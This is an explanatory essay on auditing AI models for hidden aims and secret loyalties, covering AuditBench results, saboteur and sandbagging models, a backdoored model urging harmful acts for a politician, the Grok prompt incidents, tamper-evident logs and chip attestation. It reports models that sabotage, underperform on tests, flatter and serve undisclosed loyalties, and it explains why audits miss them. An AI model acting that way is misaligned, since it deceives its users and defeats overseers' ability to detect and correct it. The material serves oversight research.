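Human auditors can attempt a particular model only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built AI auditors that could start afresh each time. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, reports that a single AI investigator found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts. It often fixated on an early guess. Running many investigators in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability and training-data search were key to finding the aim. However, the researchers had developed the investigator on this model, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

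The AuditBench experiments covered 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. An AI investigator could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues report that it succeeded in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second AI model to write many different openings for the audited model to continue.

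Interpretability tools did less well than the best behavioural ones, which seems to contradict the earlier result. The difference probably comes partly from how the models learned their behaviour. Interpretability tools helped somewhat with one group of models trained on documents describing the behaviour, as Marks's model was, but helped little with models trained on examples of it. Across all tools, success averaged 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The investigator also misread good evidence. When summaries described a model growing increasingly enthusiastic, it concluded that the model was flattering its users.

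A human helped considerably in a simpler test. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of five models, three trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two harmless. A human auditor working with an AI auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. The AI auditor alone caught only one of the three saboteurs, because it lost incriminating conversations when summarising thousands of transcripts. Nobody had trained these saboteurs to hide, however. The UK's AI Security Institute set a harder task, in which some of five models had learned to underperform on tests, and reported mixed success with ten detection methods.

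A clean audit is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden aim. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that R's model has a hidden preference, and uses a method that finds such preferences 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the method finds nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden preference is still about 30%.

### Models loyal to one person

In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues (2026) describe a version of design control in which a model serves a specific person or organisation. They call this a secret loyalty if nobody has disclosed it to the model's operators, auditors or users.

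Lamerton and Roger (2026) built models of this kind in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained three sizes of an open model to encourage certain users with extreme views to commit harmful acts that would benefit one politician. The models otherwise behaved normally. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of suitable test conversations, and almost never when the conversation concerned a different politician.

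The researchers then tried five kinds of fixed behavioural test. Without the politician's name, the tests never detected the loyalty, even when they drew on the circumstances that triggered it. With the name, the highest detection rate was 17%, and many tests still detected nothing. Each figure comes from only 30 answers, so the percentages are rough.

Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor rated 100 conversations sampled from each dataset by how concerning they were. When planted examples made up 12.5% of the data, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were planted. When they made up about 3%, one of the three with the highest rating was planted, which would still give an investigator a reason to ask where the data came from.

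An auditor who has only the model must test separately for each person it might be loyal to. Testing 100 politicians in 10 sets of circumstances, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 20,000 conversations. The auditor would also need to compare the results with those from an ordinary model. When Lamerton and Roger tested for the loyalty using everything they knew about it, one small model that hadn't been trained to have this loyalty gave loyal-looking answers 70% of the time.

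A trading firm has far fewer candidates to check, because any supplier its AI favors must be one the firm can buy from. *A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI*, an entry in a July 2026 hackathon, suggests a suitable test. The model it tested denied any loyalty when asked. But in business scenarios that were identical except for the company's name, the model recommended strict scrutiny for one company and made excuses for the other. A weekend's work on one small model is weak evidence that the method is reliable.

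An investigator could offer R's agent the same part at $8.40 and at $9.10, on otherwise identical terms, and put the name of each of the firm's 40 suppliers on the $9.10 offer in turn. Twenty runs for each supplier would give 800 simulated decisions. The agent should start each run with an empty memory, so that past dealings with K do not affect its choice. If it chose the $9.10 offer 19 times out of 20 when the offer carried K's name, and no more than twice for any other supplier, it would clearly favour K.

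### Whom an aim serves and who put it there

Even a successful audit of this kind identifies K, not R. Researchers can sometimes get a model to reveal whom it favours. One AuditBench model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When the investigator made it write users' messages, it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the investigator to the right answer in most attempts.

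But the beneficiary may have had no part in the training. Researchers trained another AuditBench model to subtly favor Russia's geopolitical interests for the experiment. An auditor who correctly identified that preference would be wrong to conclude that Russia had arranged it.

The model's own explanation may also be unreliable. Treutlein and colleagues trained one of their saboteur models on invented documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic after seeing serious safety violations. If that model explained its motive, it might repeat that story, which does not mention the people who trained it to sabotage.

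The preference for K could have several origins. R might own K and have ordered the training, a salesperson at K might have paid an engineer to do it, or the engineer might have innocently trained the model on the past orders of a trader who liked K. The resulting models could behave identically, so telling these cases apart usually requires records from outside the model that show who supplied the examples, who paid for the training and who owns K.

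*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) calls for records of this kind to protect advanced AI systems from secret modification. Developers would set up access controls and keep tamper-proof logs, along with auditable records of which data they used and where it came from. Those records could help expose R, but only if whoever trained the agent's model had kept them.

### Two incidents at Grok

Someone who can edit a model's system prompt can change how it behaves without secretly training it. In 2025, the public got an unusual view of this through Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

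On 14 May, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to users on X. Users noticed the effect. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that for several hours Grok made false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. In a statement published by IT-Online, xAI said that an unauthorised change had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic".

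xAI said that whoever made the change had got around its review process, but Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) notes that it did not disclose who was responsible. The company began publishing Grok's prompts. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that it promised extra checks and a monitoring team on duty around the clock. xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, in which Grok briefly censored some sources.

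In July, users found that a new version, Grok 4, sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before answering controversial questions. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes hearing about this from other users and reproducing it on his first attempt by asking which side Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. The test required a $22.50 subscription but no special access. Willison (2025) told the Associated Press that users could watch Grok search X for Musk's posts.

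The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that Grok 4 had no official instruction to follow Musk. xAI explained, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own and, knowing that xAI had made it, searched for what the company or Musk had said. xAI changed the prompt and published the details.

That explanation is plausible, although it comes from the company behind the product. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* uses the case to illustrate what an undisclosed loyalty could look like, whether or not anyone intended it. The public learned in May that somebody had given an instruction, but not who that was. Apparently nobody had told the model to follow the views it was following in July, but the public did learn whose views they were.

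R's agent might also defer to R without being told to. If its files show that R must approve large payments, it could search R's old messages and choose whatever R seems to like. Under the British definition of a shadow director, R could argue that this involves no direction or instruction. A claimant would have a stronger argument under the Australian definition, which also covers a person's "wishes".

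### Logs that R cannot rewrite

xAI's published prompts help outsiders only if they match the prompts that Grok actually uses, and an investigator of R's firm would have the same worry about its records. An append-only log addresses part of this problem. People can add entries to it, but cannot change or delete old ones without leaving evidence. The evidence comes from a hash, a short fingerprint that a standard formula calculates from a piece of text. Changing one letter produces a completely different hash.

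Suppose that R adds a line to the agent's prompt at 8:05 one morning, telling it to buy from K:

1. The system logs the line, the time and the account that added it. The account also adds a digital signature, made with a secret key.
2. The system calculates the entry's hash and copies it into the next entry, which might be an order to K.
3. Every later entry includes the hash of the entry before it, which links them all in a chain.
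4. Each evening the system sends the latest hash to someone outside the firm, such as its auditor.

If R deleted the 8:05 entry a month later, the chain would break. R could recalculate all the later hashes, but the last one for each day would no longer match the auditor's copy. With a common hash formula, the auditor has to store only 64 characters a day, however many orders the firm places.

The log has two weaknesses. If R borrowed the nominee's key, the log would record and preserve the nominee's name instead of R's. If an instruction was never logged, the chain would show no gap. Delaware's draft, which would require an AIC's manager and member to sign a record of each action, has both weaknesses.

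### What a chip can certify

Hardware attestation can help rule out unlogged instructions. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a sealed area where the machine's administrator can't alter a running program or read its secrets. The chip issues a signed certificate containing a hash of the program, which anyone with the source code can check by calculating the hash themselves. If that code accepts an instruction only after logging it, a matching hash is strong evidence that nobody bypassed the log, provided the hardware is secure.

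In 2024, members of Nous Research, an AI group, and Flashbots, a blockchain research organisation, used this method to give an AI agent sole control of an X account. Nous Research's *Setting your pet rock free* explains that observers normally cannot tell whether an AI's posts come from the AI or from a person who knows the password. The agent, TEE_HEE, ran inside a trusted execution environment. Its program changed the passwords of an email account and the X account to ones no human had seen, removed the phone number and connected apps from the X account, and ended all existing sessions. The chip then issued a certificate naming the account, and the agent began posting every 30 minutes.

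The certificate supports two useful conclusions: the published program was running, and the people who had set it up could not log in and post as the agent. This is much better evidence than a promise to leave the agent alone. It still left the humans with some power:

- The AI model ran outside the sealed area. The team had to trust OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to AI models, to run the right one faithfully.
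- After seven days, the program would release the account's passwords to its human administrator.
- The team could shut down the agent at any time by cutting the power to its only machine.

The certificate also doesn't show who chose the model and wrote the prompt, or for whose benefit. Nous Research argues that an agent without proof of sole control over its accounts is "just a sophisticated puppet", but an agent with such proof may also be carrying out someone else's plan. If R put a preference for K in the trading agent's goals before sealing it, the certificate would correctly show that nobody was interfering with the agent. R could then cite the certificate as evidence that the machine decides everything.

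### Registering the agent and its author

A registry could issue each agent a secret key for signing orders and link it to a responsible human, much as the A-corp certificate and Kurz's identity system would. That human could be R's nominee.

To be useful against design control, the registry would have to record who supplied the goals and who trained the model, along with hashes of the goals and the model. Any change would require a new entry. An investigator could then check whether the agent still had its original goals and see who claimed to have written them. That claim could be false, so the registry would need supporting evidence, such as the contract for the training work and the account used to pay for it.

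### Inspecting R's agent

In the instruction variant, the log of R's morning edits is more useful than timing analysis or any examination of the model. The device that held the signing key might then link those edits to R.

In the reserve variant, the same log might contain nothing from R, so attestation is more helpful. If the certified program includes the payment rule and its list of authorised accounts, attestation proves that somebody has a working veto. The investigator would still need the hosting company's records to find out who controls those accounts, and should check for powers outside the program, such as the ability to cut off the server.

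In the design variant, the log would have to start before the firm opened. Its first entries might then show R's account adding the preference for K. If R had trained the preference into the model instead, the investigator could identify K by swapping the suppliers' names, then repeat the test on the model as it was before R's training. If the preference appeared only after the training, that would suggest the training caused it.

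The company that trained the model might have kept the example orders, the name on the account that uploaded them and the invoice. If R trained the model privately and kept no records, the only evidence left would be R's interest in K and the consulting fees, and neither would prove that R trained it.
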